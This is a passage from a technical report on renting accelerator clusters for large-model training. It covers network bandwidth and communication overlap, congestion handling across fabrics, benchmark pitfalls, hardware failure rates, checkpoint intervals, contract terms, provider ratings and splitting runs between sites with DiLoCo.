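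In practice there is often less time, because a copy usually saves memory by processing its share of the batch in portions and adding up the gradients, so the totals are final only during the last portion. With 16 portions, the last backward pass takes about 0.24 seconds, which is just long enough to hide the exchange at 400 Gb/s. At 100 Gb/s, the exchange continues for about three quarters of a second after the pass ends.

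| Bandwidth per accelerator | Exchange alone | Step with no overlap | Step with overlap in the last of 16 portions | Step with overlap throughout the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.25 s | 6.1 s | 5.9 s | 5.9 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.0 s | 6.9 s | 6.6 s | 5.9 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 9.9 s | 15.8 s | 15.5 s | 11.9 s |

These are best cases, because moving data also uses some of the accelerators' processing power and memory bandwidth. They also cover only the gradient exchange, not the traffic between the 128 accelerators of each copy, which depends on how the engineers have divided the model.

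Communication for expert parallelism is harder to overlap with computation. The gradients can travel while the accelerators do other work, but an expert can't start on a token until the token's activations arrive, and the next layer has to wait for the results. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has the same width of 16,384, and each expert consists of three matrices of 16,384 by 4,096. Sending one token through one expert in the forward pass takes 403 million FLOP, or 1.0 microsecond at the rate above. Sending the activations there and back, at two bytes per number, moves 65.5 kilobytes, which takes 1.3 microseconds at 400 Gb/s. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the communication would therefore take longer than the expert's computation.

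Engineers can divide the tokens into two groups and compute on one while sending the other. They can also keep as many experts as possible within one server or rack, where links are faster. Both help, but they may not be enough on a slower network. At 100 Gb/s, the transfer in this example would take more than five times as long as the expert's arithmetic.

All-to-all exchanges also fill more of the switches' buffers than all-reduce does. In Meta's jobs with 128 GPUs, they filled an average of 65.6 megabytes in each switch nearest the servers, compared with 13 megabytes for all-reduce. Gangidi and colleagues conclude that all-to-all needs full bandwidth between any two halves of the cluster, while all-reduce can work with less.

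### How fabrics handle congestion and lost packets

Networks split data into packets of a few kilobytes. If packets reach a switch faster than it can send them on, they wait in its buffer. The worst case is incast, in which many machines send to one receiver at once. Once the buffer is full, the switch has to drop packets unless something stops the senders.

InfiniBand, the traditional network of supercomputers, prevents such drops by having each device send only as much data as the next one has room for. Hoefler and colleagues point out that its designers worked more than 25 years ago, when network hardware had little processing power, so they kept the cards simple by requiring packets to arrive in order and without gaps.

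RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) runs InfiniBand's transport over Ethernet, which normally drops packets under congestion. To prevent this, RoCE usually relies on priority flow control (PFC). When a buffer is nearly full, the switch sends its neighbour a pause message. But the pause also stops packets headed elsewhere. These back up in the neighbour's buffer, which may lead to further pauses. Since packets have to stay in order, each connection normally uses a single route, even if other routes are empty.

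Operators try to avoid pauses by slowing senders early. Under a scheme called DCQCN, switches mark packets when queues build up, and senders slow down in response. Meta found DCQCN so hard to tune for training that it gave up on it. In its clusters, the software that runs collective operations instead holds data back until the receiver is ready.

Newer designs send the packets of one connection over many routes at once, which engineers call spraying. Every packet carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can store it immediately, even if packets arrive out of order. *Congestion-Aware Path Selection for Load Balancing in AI Clusters* (2025) explains that failed links leave some routes with less capacity than others, so a sender that sprays packets at random will overload them.

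Amazon has its own network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), and Google connects its TPUs with its own links, called ICI. Ultra Ethernet is a standard from a consortium of more than 100 companies. Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) comes from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sivaramu, Tootoonchian and Wang, 2026) describes it as an extension of RoCE. Nvidia sells Spectrum-X, which connects over a million GPUs in total, according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026). Meta (2026) announced MetaRoCE in August.

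| Fabric | Congestion | Lost packets |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | A device sends only when the next one has buffer space | Losses are rare, because congestion doesn't cause them |
| RoCE | Switches pause their neighbours, and senders slow down when they see marked packets | Losses are rare while pausing works, but even a few slow it badly |
| Amazon EFA | Cards spread packets over many routes and adjust their sending rate | Cards resend them, and software restores the order of messages |
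| Google ICI | TPUs form a grid and pass data between direct neighbours on planned routes | Google has published few details |
| Ultra Ethernet | Cards spray packets and adapt their rate to congestion | Switches may drop the contents but forward the header, so the receiver knows at once what to request |
| MRC | Cards spray packets and temporarily avoid routes with marked packets | Cards resend only what is missing and stop using the route until tests succeed |
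| Spectrum-X | Switches send each packet through one of the emptiest ports, and cards choose between parallel networks | Pausing prevents most losses |
| MetaRoCE | Cards set a separate limit for each route, and receivers suggest a sending rate | Cards number the packets on each route, so any gap means a loss and triggers a resend |

Network designers disagree about whether congested Ethernet should pause senders or drop packets. Khashab and colleagues prefer pausing, because when packets are sprayed across several routes, a network card can't easily tell a lost packet from a late one. They say they have seen no runaway pausing in over two years of operating very large clusters. Araujo and colleagues turn pausing off because it lets one exchange delay another. Meta also turns it off, and numbers the packets on each route, which at least in principle lets the card tell lost packets from late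 ones.

No neutral test shows whether MRC or MetaRoCE is better. Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with RoCE on 64 GPUs, using the same GPUs, cards and switches. When they dropped 0.1% of packets at random, a large all-reduce over MRC barely slowed. At 1%, RoCE was close to unusable and MRC kept about a third of its intended speed. Meta reports that MetaRoCE kept about 86% at the same loss rate on 64 servers, but it doesn't describe its test in enough detail to compare the two results. Araujo and colleagues also made their test unusually harsh by dropping packets on every route at once, so MRC couldn't avoid the loss by abandoning a bad route, as it normally would.

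Nvidia also tested a scheme that, like MRC, lets the card choose each packet's whole route. With four all-to-all exchanges running on 32 servers, its speed varied between 55 and 80 gigabytes per second for large messages, while Spectrum-X reached about 92. Araujo and colleagues measured 92 gigabytes per second for MRC on 42,000 GPUs, but in a much easier test, in which each server exchanged data only with a neighbour. OpenAI has trained its recent frontier models over MRC, which is good evidence that the design works at that scale but doesn't show which fabric would have been faster.

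### Three comparisons from rented and owned clusters

In October 2025, Red Hat published tests of the same 8-billion-parameter model on two virtualized IBM Cloud clusters. The first had servers with two Nvidia L40S accelerators each. Red Hat compared the default "pod" network of OpenShift, its software for running containers, with separate 100 Gb/s virtual network cards. The pod network wraps every packet in another one, which takes processor time. One server trained on 2.04 samples per second. Eight servers reached 5.46 over the pod network and 12.68, or 132% more, with the separate cards.

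Perfect scaling would have given 16.3 samples per second. Training reached about a third of that over the pod network and about four fifths over the separate cards. Red Hat gave each server as many separate cards as there were servers in the job, so the eight-server comparison changed the number of cards as well as the kind of network, and the 132% can't all be due to avoiding the pod network.

The second cluster had two servers with eight H100s each, and here the network made an even bigger difference. These are the results in samples per second:

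| Configuration | Throughput |
|---|---|
| One server | 21.34 |
| Two servers, pod network | 3.46 |
| Two servers, virtual card of 200 Gb/s | 12.28 |
| Two servers, direct access to a card of 400 Gb/s | 40.36 |
| The same with RDMA | 40.58 |

With either of the slower networks, training on two rented servers was slower than training on one. "Direct access" here means SR-IOV, the technique from the previous section that lets a VM bypass the hypervisor's networking software.

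The direct card also had twice the nominal bandwidth, which can explain only part of the gain. With the 200 Gb/s virtual card, each sample took 81 milliseconds. Even if the servers had spent all of that time waiting for data, doubling the bandwidth would have cut it only to about 41 milliseconds, or 25 samples per second. The servers reached 40 samples per second, so the virtual card must have been delivering far less than 200 Gb/s, which Red Hat attributes to the hypervisor.

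RDMA added almost nothing in Red Hat's test, but the test used two servers and a small model, so it doesn't show that customers can do without RDMA. On IBM's much larger Vela cluster, RDMA was far faster than ordinary networking, and Red Hat expects it to matter for larger models. Red Hat's test also found that, over virtual network cards, the L40S could fully overlap communication with computation but the H100 couldn't. A faster accelerator finishes its computation sooner, which leaves less time for communication, so a network that was adequate for one generation of chips may be too slow for the next.

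*Network and Storage Benchmarks for LLM Training on the Cloud*, by a blogger under the name maknee, reported a similar gap on 16 H100s rented from Nebius. Training Google's Gemma 3 12B took 39.8 seconds per step over default Ethernet and 4.4 seconds over InfiniBand. The blogger ran the tests while collaborating with SkyPilot, whose software turns on the faster network with a single setting.

This result shows how much training can slow down when a customer rents expensive accelerators but keeps the default network. It is very weak evidence about Ethernet and InfiniBand as technologies, because the Ethernet configuration had one 10 Gb/s card per server while the InfiniBand one had eight 400 Gb/s cards, or 320 times the bandwidth. It also shows diminishing returns, since training was only nine times faster with all that bandwidth, and extra bandwidth doesn't help once the accelerators no longer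 wait for data.

Meta made a much fairer comparison when it built two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs for training Llama 3. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta reveals details of two new 24k GPU AI clusters*, both had 400 Gb/s connections, but one used RoCE and the other InfiniBand. Until then, Meta's largest RoCE cluster had only 4,000 GPUs and its largest InfiniBand cluster had 16,000 (Meta, 2024). It built the new RoCE cluster to be ready quickly and the InfiniBand one to provide full bandwidth between any two halves of the cluster. InfoQ (2024) reported that Meta tuned both until they performed equally well on generative AI.

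Meta's claim of equal performance is credible because the company later trained a large version of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs of the RoCE cluster. But achieving equal performance took a lot of engineering, including changes to routing, collective software and job placement. A customer can't assume that a smaller provider has done the same work. Meta's clusters also date from 2024, and newer accelerators and the sprayed fabrics have changed the choice of network since then.

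### Why equal bandwidth on paper can train at different speeds

The usual network benchmark is nccl-tests, an Nvidia program that times collective operations. It reports "bus bandwidth", which is adjusted for the type of operation and the number of accelerators so that engineers can compare it with the speed of the network card. If an all-reduce of 6.25 gigabytes across 128 accelerators takes 0.25 seconds, the bus bandwidth is about 50 gigabytes per second, the full speed of a 400 Gb/s card.

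Some providers fail even this basic test. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 companies that rent out GPUs and recommended only 37. The reviewers expected nccl-tests to run at full bandwidth. The critical failures they describe include leaving direct RDMA to the accelerators disabled and failing to turn off a server feature called ACS. Some providers first tried to set up RDMA under Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, only when they heard that the reviewers were coming.

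A bad network can still have a good average. To find out why a cluster is slow, engineers have to vary which servers are tested, how many connections they use and when the test runs.

**Oversubscribed switches.** A fabric is oversubscribed if the servers below a group of switches can send more data than the links above those switches can carry. Oversubscription saves money on switches and optical cables. Lockwood reports in *Meta's H100 clusters* that the top tier of the Llama 3 cluster was oversubscribed by 7 to 1, although the links below it had twice the capacity the servers needed. If all accelerators in one zone sent data to another zone at the same time, each would get 400/7 ≈ 57 Gb/s.

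Measured bandwidth stays high until a benchmark spans more than one zone, then falls. The drop is clearest in an all-to-all test, because much of its data crosses between zones. A ring all-reduce can look fine on the same cluster, because only the few ring neighbours in different zones use the lower-bandwidth links between them. A customer who plans to train a mixture-of-experts model across zones should therefore ask for an all-to-all result at full size, or run a test in which every server sends data to a partner in the other half of the cluster.

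**Scattered placement.** A provider may spread a customer's servers across a data center, wherever it has room. This does little harm on a fabric without oversubscription. Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 Gb/s on an 800 Gb/s card whether or not the data crossed the upper tier of switches. Only the delay increased, from 5.1 to 6.5 microseconds. On an oversubscribed fabric, however, scattering can force much more traffic through the narrow links. Meta's scheduler uses the location of each server to divide a job so that as little data as possible crosses between zones.

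Placement can explain why two rentals of the same size from the same provider give different results. To check, engineers can run the benchmark first with the servers arranged by switch and then in random order. If the random order is much slower, placement matters on that cluster, and the customer should ask the provider for a map of the switches or a guarantee that the servers will be close together.

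**Colliding routes.** On ordinary Ethernet, a switch chooses a connection's route by applying a formula to the connection's addresses. Two large transfers may share a link while another link stays empty. In an example from Hoefler and colleagues, a small network has four routes between two servers, so two connections have a 25% chance of taking the same one. With more connections, some collisions are almost certain. If 32 accelerators each pick one of 32 links at random, about 12 links on average will carry nothing.

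Khashab and colleagues measured how fast pairs of GPUs could send data through the top switches, using 64 servers with 400 Gb/s network cards. Over standard RoCE, the median pair got 300 Gb/s and some got only 25 Gb/s. Over Spectrum-X, 99% of the pairs got at least 377 Gb/s.

Collisions cause a wide spread in speed between pairs, and different pairs are slow after a restart because new connections take new routes. Another sign of collisions is that the benchmark runs faster when each pair divides its data among several connections. In the 64-GPU test by Araujo and colleagues, RoCE with one connection per pair reached only about half the possible all-reduce speed. Adding connections helped, with little gain beyond eight, but MRC with one connection was still faster. A pair that stays slow after a restart and with more connections more likely has a bad cable or card.

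**Neighbours' traffic.** Other customers can slow a job without sharing its servers. Khashab and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers scattered at random across a 36-server cluster. Over standard RoCE, a training step took 735 milliseconds, but this rose by about 60%, to 1.18 seconds, when another 16 servers began sending heavy traffic. Over Spectrum-X, a step took about 668 milliseconds with or without that traffic. Nvidia, which sells Spectrum-X, chose both the traffic and the RoCE network's settings, so a 60% slowdown is possible but not necessarily typical.

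Araujo and colleagues found the same weakness in a smaller test. Seven machines sent data to one receiver over RoCE, while an eighth sent data to an idle machine in the same rack. The eighth machine's transfer should have been unaffected, but it lost about a quarter of its speed. With eight connections per transfer, the average loss was smaller, but the speed fell from 400 to 100 Gb/s in some seconds. MRC avoided the problem.

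This fault is easy to miss in an acceptance test because a new cluster may not have other customers yet. The benchmark can then run at full speed at first and slow down a week later, even though the customer's software hasn't changed. It helps to repeat the benchmark at different hours for several days, and to look at the slowest results instead of the average. The customer can also create competing traffic by running all-to-all on half of its servers, then time the other half with and without that traffic.

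That last test is also worth running on a dedicated cluster, because a large job performs several collective operations at once, and its gradient exchange can slow its own expert traffic just as another customer's job would.

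## Planning for failures during a months-long rental

A cluster that passes every acceptance test will still break down many times during a three-month run. The time lost depends on how often the run stops, how much work the accelerators have to repeat after each stop, and how long a restart takes. A company that owns its cluster can work to reduce all three, but a renter depends on the provider for much of that.

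### Why one failed chip stops the run

Frontier training is normally synchronous, meaning that all accelerators complete each step together. If one fails, the others wait for data that never arrives. The copy of the model that was partly stored on the failed accelerator can't continue without those weights. The other copies could continue, but the usual software for collective operations fixes the list of participants when the job starts. Engineers therefore stop the whole job, replace the faulty server if necessary, restart every process and load the latest checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's data. The accelerators then repeat every step since that checkpoint. A verifier may later want the checkpoint as evidence.

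Larger clusters stop more often because they have more parts that can fail. If parts fail independently, the average time between failures is the average lifetime of one part divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first network link failure in under half an hour if each link lasts five years on average.

Goodput is the share of elapsed time that produces training progress the run keeps. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* divides the lost time into saving checkpoints, repeating lost work and recovering from failures. Goodput is separate from utilization, and multiplying the two gives the share of peak compute that becomes lasting progress. At 40% utilization, the invented run on 20,480 accelerators would take 68 days without failures and 75 days at 90% goodput.

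### How often Meta's runs stopped

The best-documented case is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which ran on Meta's own cluster and is now more than two years old. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours across the cluster, or one per GPU in almost six years.

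Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. By the paper's counts, GPUs and their memory caused 268 of them, or 64%. The figure in its text is 58.7%, but one of the percentages behind that figure doesn't match its count. Meta still kept goodput above 90%, and its engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

Meta later had fewer interruptions per server on a larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8. Goodput on the larger job was 95% to 97%.

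The paper puts the failure rate on 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, whereas scaling up the rate on 32,000 GPUs in proportion would give one about every 50 minutes. It describes the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Either way, a customer should allow for failures increasing faster than the number of chips.

### Newer racks

No operator seems to have published a comparable count for rack-scale systems such as the GB200 NVL72. Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that nobody had yet done a large training run on these racks, and that the copper backplane connecting the 72 GPUs was unreliable even after long testing. OpenAI has since trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in such racks, so large runs are possible, but this doesn't show how often the run stopped.

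*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is closer to a renter's situation because it describes training on providers' clusters. Power faults caused most of the server failures in one category, and the provider fixed them promptly. Most NVLink faults came from failed switches between the GPUs. The report's percentages measure how recoveries turned out, not how often failures happened.

The clearest change is that one fault can now take out many more chips. With H100s, a fault usually took out one server of eight GPUs. With an NVL72, according to Nanos and colleagues, a single faulty part can force the operator to take the whole 72-GPU rack out of service. After replacing a backplane, technicians have to align the connectors, install matching firmware on every component, recalibrate the links and test everything under load. Providers told Nanos and colleagues that this takes from nine hours to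 several days.

New hardware also fails in ways that operators haven't seen before, as *SIGMA* (2025) found on recently introduced accelerators. A customer who rents the first racks of a new generation should therefore plan for a higher failure rate than Meta's.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving often wastes time on saving, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save stops training for *s* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average, and the job saves every *T* minutes. Saving then takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the time. A failure destroys *T*/2 minutes of work on average, so repeated work takes up *T*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

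**interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)**

At Llama 3's failure rate, *M* is 186 minutes. If each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work each take about 5% of the time, or about 10% together, before counting restarts. Meta must have done better than this to keep goodput above 90%, and it reports shortening both saving and start-up.

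With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, an interruption comes every 30 minutes. The best interval between checkpoints falls to about 8 minutes, and the share of time lost rises to about 26%.

At twelve bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model takes up at least 4.8 terabytes. Even a one-minute save would require storage that can write at least 80 gigabytes per second.

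With asynchronous saving, the accelerators stop only while they copy their data to the server's main memory. Training then continues while the processor writes the copy to storage. If the pause lasts five seconds, the results are much better:

| Accelerators | Pause for each save | Best interval | Time lost before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 16,384 | 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |
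| 100,000 | 1 minute | 7.8 minutes | 26% |
| 100,000 | 5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 7% |

The asynchronous figures understate the loss, because a checkpoint can't be used until the processor has finished writing it. If writing takes a minute, each failure destroys one more minute of work, which raises the loss on 100,000 accelerators from 7% to about 11%.

### The cost of restarting

Once saving checkpoints is fast, restarts become the bigger problem. A ten-minute restart takes up about 5% of the time if failures come every 186 minutes, but 33% if they come every 30 minutes.

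Salpekar and colleagues found that restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Setting up the connections for collective operations took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. At the largest scale, a full restart took up to ten minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves 8 minutes (44%) for training, including any time spent repeating lost work. Faster storage would help little. In one restart that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, loading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed step.

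Meta handles failures by letting the healthy copies of the model keep training. In a test on 98,000 H100s, engineers divided the cluster among 12 copies and deliberately stopped one. The other 11 paused, then resumed training. When the stopped copy returned, it fetched the current weights from a healthy one and contributed a gradient of zero for one step, after which its state matched the others. Training stopped across the whole cluster for about three minutes in total.

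With a failure every 18 minutes, this would mean 8 minutes of full training, 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 copies and 3 minutes of standstill. Goodput would be (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 in this formula, but only 11/12 gives its result.) The 80% is calculated from one short test. Meta checked the effect on model quality separately, with much smaller models on 256 GPUs, and found no lasting harm.

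Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that restoring a run from the memory of other accelerators, instead of from storage, keeps failures from limiting the size of training runs. Meta's test supports this in that it shows a run on 100,000 GPUs is possible. But the customer would still pay for a fifth of the rental and get no training from it.

Renters can use similar software, but it has drawbacks. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) found in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that TorchFT, an open-source version, made training over 10% slower in their first tests. Amazon's version works only on Amazon's cloud and needs extra accelerator memory. On a cluster that rarely fails, using the software could cost more than the failures would.

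### What the provider controls

Spare servers are the most important preparation for failures because they let a job restart without waiting for a repair. Suppose one server in a 16,384-GPU run breaks and takes 24 hours to repair. Engineers need 5 minutes to identify the broken server and 10 minutes to restart the job, and the run loses about 10 minutes of work. With a spare ready, the cluster loses 25 minutes, or roughly 6,800 accelerator-hours, plus 192 while the broken server is out of use. If the job has to wait for the repair, the cluster loses about 400,000 accelerator-hours.

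Experienced providers told Nanos and colleagues that they keep 2% to 6% of their servers as spares. The team behind the open model K2 kept four spare servers for the 60 it was using, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says companies can end up buying 10% to 20% more hardware than they need, though Google has an interest in making unreliable clusters sound expensive. Some failures don't use up a spare because, according to *Leto* (2026), a memory error may kill a process but leave the GPU fit to restart immediately.

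Other faults are much harder to find, and access to the hardware matters more for these. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions involved corrupted numbers, which engineers traced to just seven servers. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped in value. An owner can remove a suspect server and test it for as long as necessary, whereas a renter may hand it back to the provider and later receive the same server again.

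Logs help narrow down the cause of a failure. The operators in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) detect failures mainly through XID codes, fault numbers that Nvidia's driver writes to the operating system's log. A customer who runs the driver can read these codes, but the records of switches, power and cooling usually stay with the provider.

The provider also decides when to do maintenance. If it updates servers one at a time, each update can stop the entire run, so the customer wants as many updates as possible done in one window. Finally, the provider may take capacity back. It can reclaim discounted "preemptible" machines at short notice, so they are a poor choice for a synchronous run. Even large contracts can end early. The 90 days' notice in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI would be enough to finish a 68-day run, but not a four-month one.

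### Terms to settle in the contract

Providers usually state their promises in a service-level agreement (SLA), often as a percentage of uptime. A synchronous run needs all its servers working at once, so a high uptime for each server is useful only if there are enough spares. If 2,048 servers are each up 99% of the time and fail independently, about 20 are down at any moment, and all 2,048 are up together only about a billionth of the time.

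In their 2025 review, Nanos and colleagues found three kinds of SLA for NVL72 racks, which have 18 servers of four GPUs each:

- 99% uptime for each server and 95% for the rack, with the rack counting as up if 16 servers work.
- 99% for each server and no promise for the rack. The customer gets only 16 servers, and the provider keeps the other two as spares or uses them for something else.
- 95% for the rack, with all 18 servers working.

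A 95% uptime promise allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month without compensation. CoreWeave and Oracle have begun to offer 99% for whole racks, which allows 7.2 hours. One backplane replacement would cause more downtime than that unless the provider had a spare rack ready.

Compensation is often tiny compared with the loss. In the example above, a refund for the broken server would cover 192 accelerator-hours, less than 3% of what the failure cost even with a spare available. These are the terms that a customer should try to get in writing:

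| Subject | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Spares | How many there are, whether they sit on the same fabric, and how quickly the provider must swap one in |
| Repairs | The longest permitted repair time for a server and for a rack |
| Uptime | Whether it applies to servers, racks or the whole cluster, and how many interruptions the provider may cause |
| Monitoring | Which checks the provider runs, how soon it reports faults, and whether the customer can reject a server that has failed before |
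| Logs | Access to records of drivers, switches, power and temperature, and how long the provider keeps them |
| Maintenance | Notice periods, fixed windows and the customer's right to postpone |
| Withdrawal | No preemption, and a notice period longer than the planned run |
| Compensation | Whether it covers the accelerators left idle, and whether it reduces the current bill or only a future one |

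### What provider ratings can tell a customer

ClusterMAX, the rating of cloud providers that Nanos and colleagues produce for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers reliability as well as networks. For version 2.0, the reviewers tested clusters for about five days, interviewed more than 140 users, and compared providers on ten criteria, including security, monitoring and price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists CoreWeave alone in the platinum tier, five providers in gold (including Nebius, Oracle and Microsoft's Azure), 12 in silver (including Google and Amazon) and 19 in bronze.

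The reviewers found large differences in how providers handle failures. Some charged customers for servers that were down with broken hardware. Companies that rent out both Nvidia and AMD chips tended to have worse monitoring on the AMD clusters, which often lacked automatic repairs.

But the reviewers admit that they "can't measure reliability at scale over time". Testing a small cluster for five days reveals little about how reliable a large one will be over three months, so the interviews are probably better evidence than the tests. Providers also received the criteria in advance, so the tests may reflect their best performance.

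In 2026, Nanos and colleagues estimated that large training jobs cost 5% to 15% less in total with gold-tier providers than with silver-tier ones at the same GPU price. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own calculator and depends on assumptions about failures and repairs. Customers can enter their own figures, so the calculator is more useful than the estimate.

SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds work better for ruling out bad providers than for choosing between two good ones. One criterion gives weight to partnerships, including investment by Nvidia or AMD, which doesn't directly affect whether a cluster works. SemiAnalysis also sells research to large GPU buyers and financial firms, though Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no client's payments depend on the ratings. CoreWeave advertises its top rating in *SemiAnalysis’s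 Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*. None of this shows that the ratings are biased.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis announced in its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that it was re-testing every provider for version 3.0. Before signing, a customer should ask the provider for a record, which no rating includes, of every interruption over the previous three months on a cluster of similar size and hardware, with the time the provider took to fix each one.

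## Splitting a run between sites or providers

A customer who can't rent enough chips in one place, often because of limited electric power, may be able to rent the rest somewhere else. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place in the United States but easier to find across several counties or states. But the parts of a training run have to keep exchanging data, and the connection between two sites is usually far slower than the network inside either of them.

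A company can get around this by building a very fast private link between its campuses, which lets it train almost as if they were a single campus. Or it can use an algorithm that only rarely sends data between them. Such algorithms work over much slower connections, but they change how the model is trained, so it may turn out slightly worse.

### Why the chips are normally close together

In ordinary training, machines exchange gradients at every step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that one exchange for a model with billions of parameters takes tens of minutes over a home connection of a few hundred megabits per second. In a data center, a whole step can take less than a second.

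Distance also adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of optical fiber, so a message takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Tensor parallelism is far too slow over such distances. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model needs 512 exchanges for each portion of the batch, which would add more than 2.5 seconds of delay at 1,000 km. Data parallelism needs only one large exchange per step, so engineers who split a run between sites usually give each site its own copy of the model.

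### Private links between campuses

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take 4.8 seconds. With 6 million Gb/s of bandwidth between neighbouring sites, exchanging gradients would take about 0.22 seconds, only 0.024 seconds of it because of distance. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

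This result depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens per step, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published research. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If the batch could be only a quarter as large as Epoch AI assumes, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the same exchange would lengthen it by up to 18%. Engineers could run some of the exchange during computation, so the plan might still work, but with much less room for error.

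Large developers already split training runs between sites, over shorter distances or as tests. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google wants its new Virgo network to make a whole campus work as a single system.

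Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer the largest single site they can get power for, because each extra site requires more permits and adds equipment that can fail. OpenAI's Astra run, at a single site, fits that expectation. A customer who rents from two competing providers is in a weaker position than Google or Microsoft, because neither provider has much reason to build a private link to the other.

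### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is an algorithm from Google DeepMind that lets each site train alone for a long time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe the procedure:

1. All sites start with the same weights, and each gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps, typically several hundred, using an ordinary optimizer and its own fast fabric. The copies gradually drift apart.
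3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is called an outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients over the slow link.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the old weights. Every site loads the result and starts the next round.

**new weights = outer optimizer(old weights, average of (old weights − each site's weights))**

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average from the starting weight would give 0.92, the mean of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which also includes changes from earlier rounds. If those changes were in the same direction, the weight might move further, say to 0.89. In the DiLoCo experiments, Nesterov momentum worked much better than simple averaging.

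Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight workers that exchanged data every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). This was slightly better than the 15.30 reached by ordinary training, which used the same amount of data and computation but exchanged data at every step, 500 times as often. Spending the same computation on eight times as many ordinary steps gave 14.72, but took eight times as long. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. The largest model tested had only 400 million parameters, so the paper alone provides little evidence about frontier training.

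### Two sites and 100 billion parameters

Suppose two sites each train a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, and each step takes six seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send the other 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a 100 Gb/s link. If the sites exchange gradients after every step, each step takes 22 seconds, about 270% longer. If they use DiLoCo and exchange changes to the weights every 100 steps, the exchange adds 16 seconds to every 600 seconds of training, or less than 3%.

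The table shows how much longer training takes if the chips wait during every exchange:

| Exchange | 100 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 267% | 2,667% | 26,667% |
| Every 30 steps | 9% | 89% | 889% |
| Every 100 steps | 2.7% | 27% | 267% |
| Every 500 steps | 0.5% | 5% | 53% |

The customer could also keep ordinary training and get a faster link. Exchanging data at every step would need about 5,300 Gb/s to add no more than 5% to the training time. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gb/s each, so seven channels would be enough. That is a lot of bandwidth to rent, but not much for a company with its own fiber.

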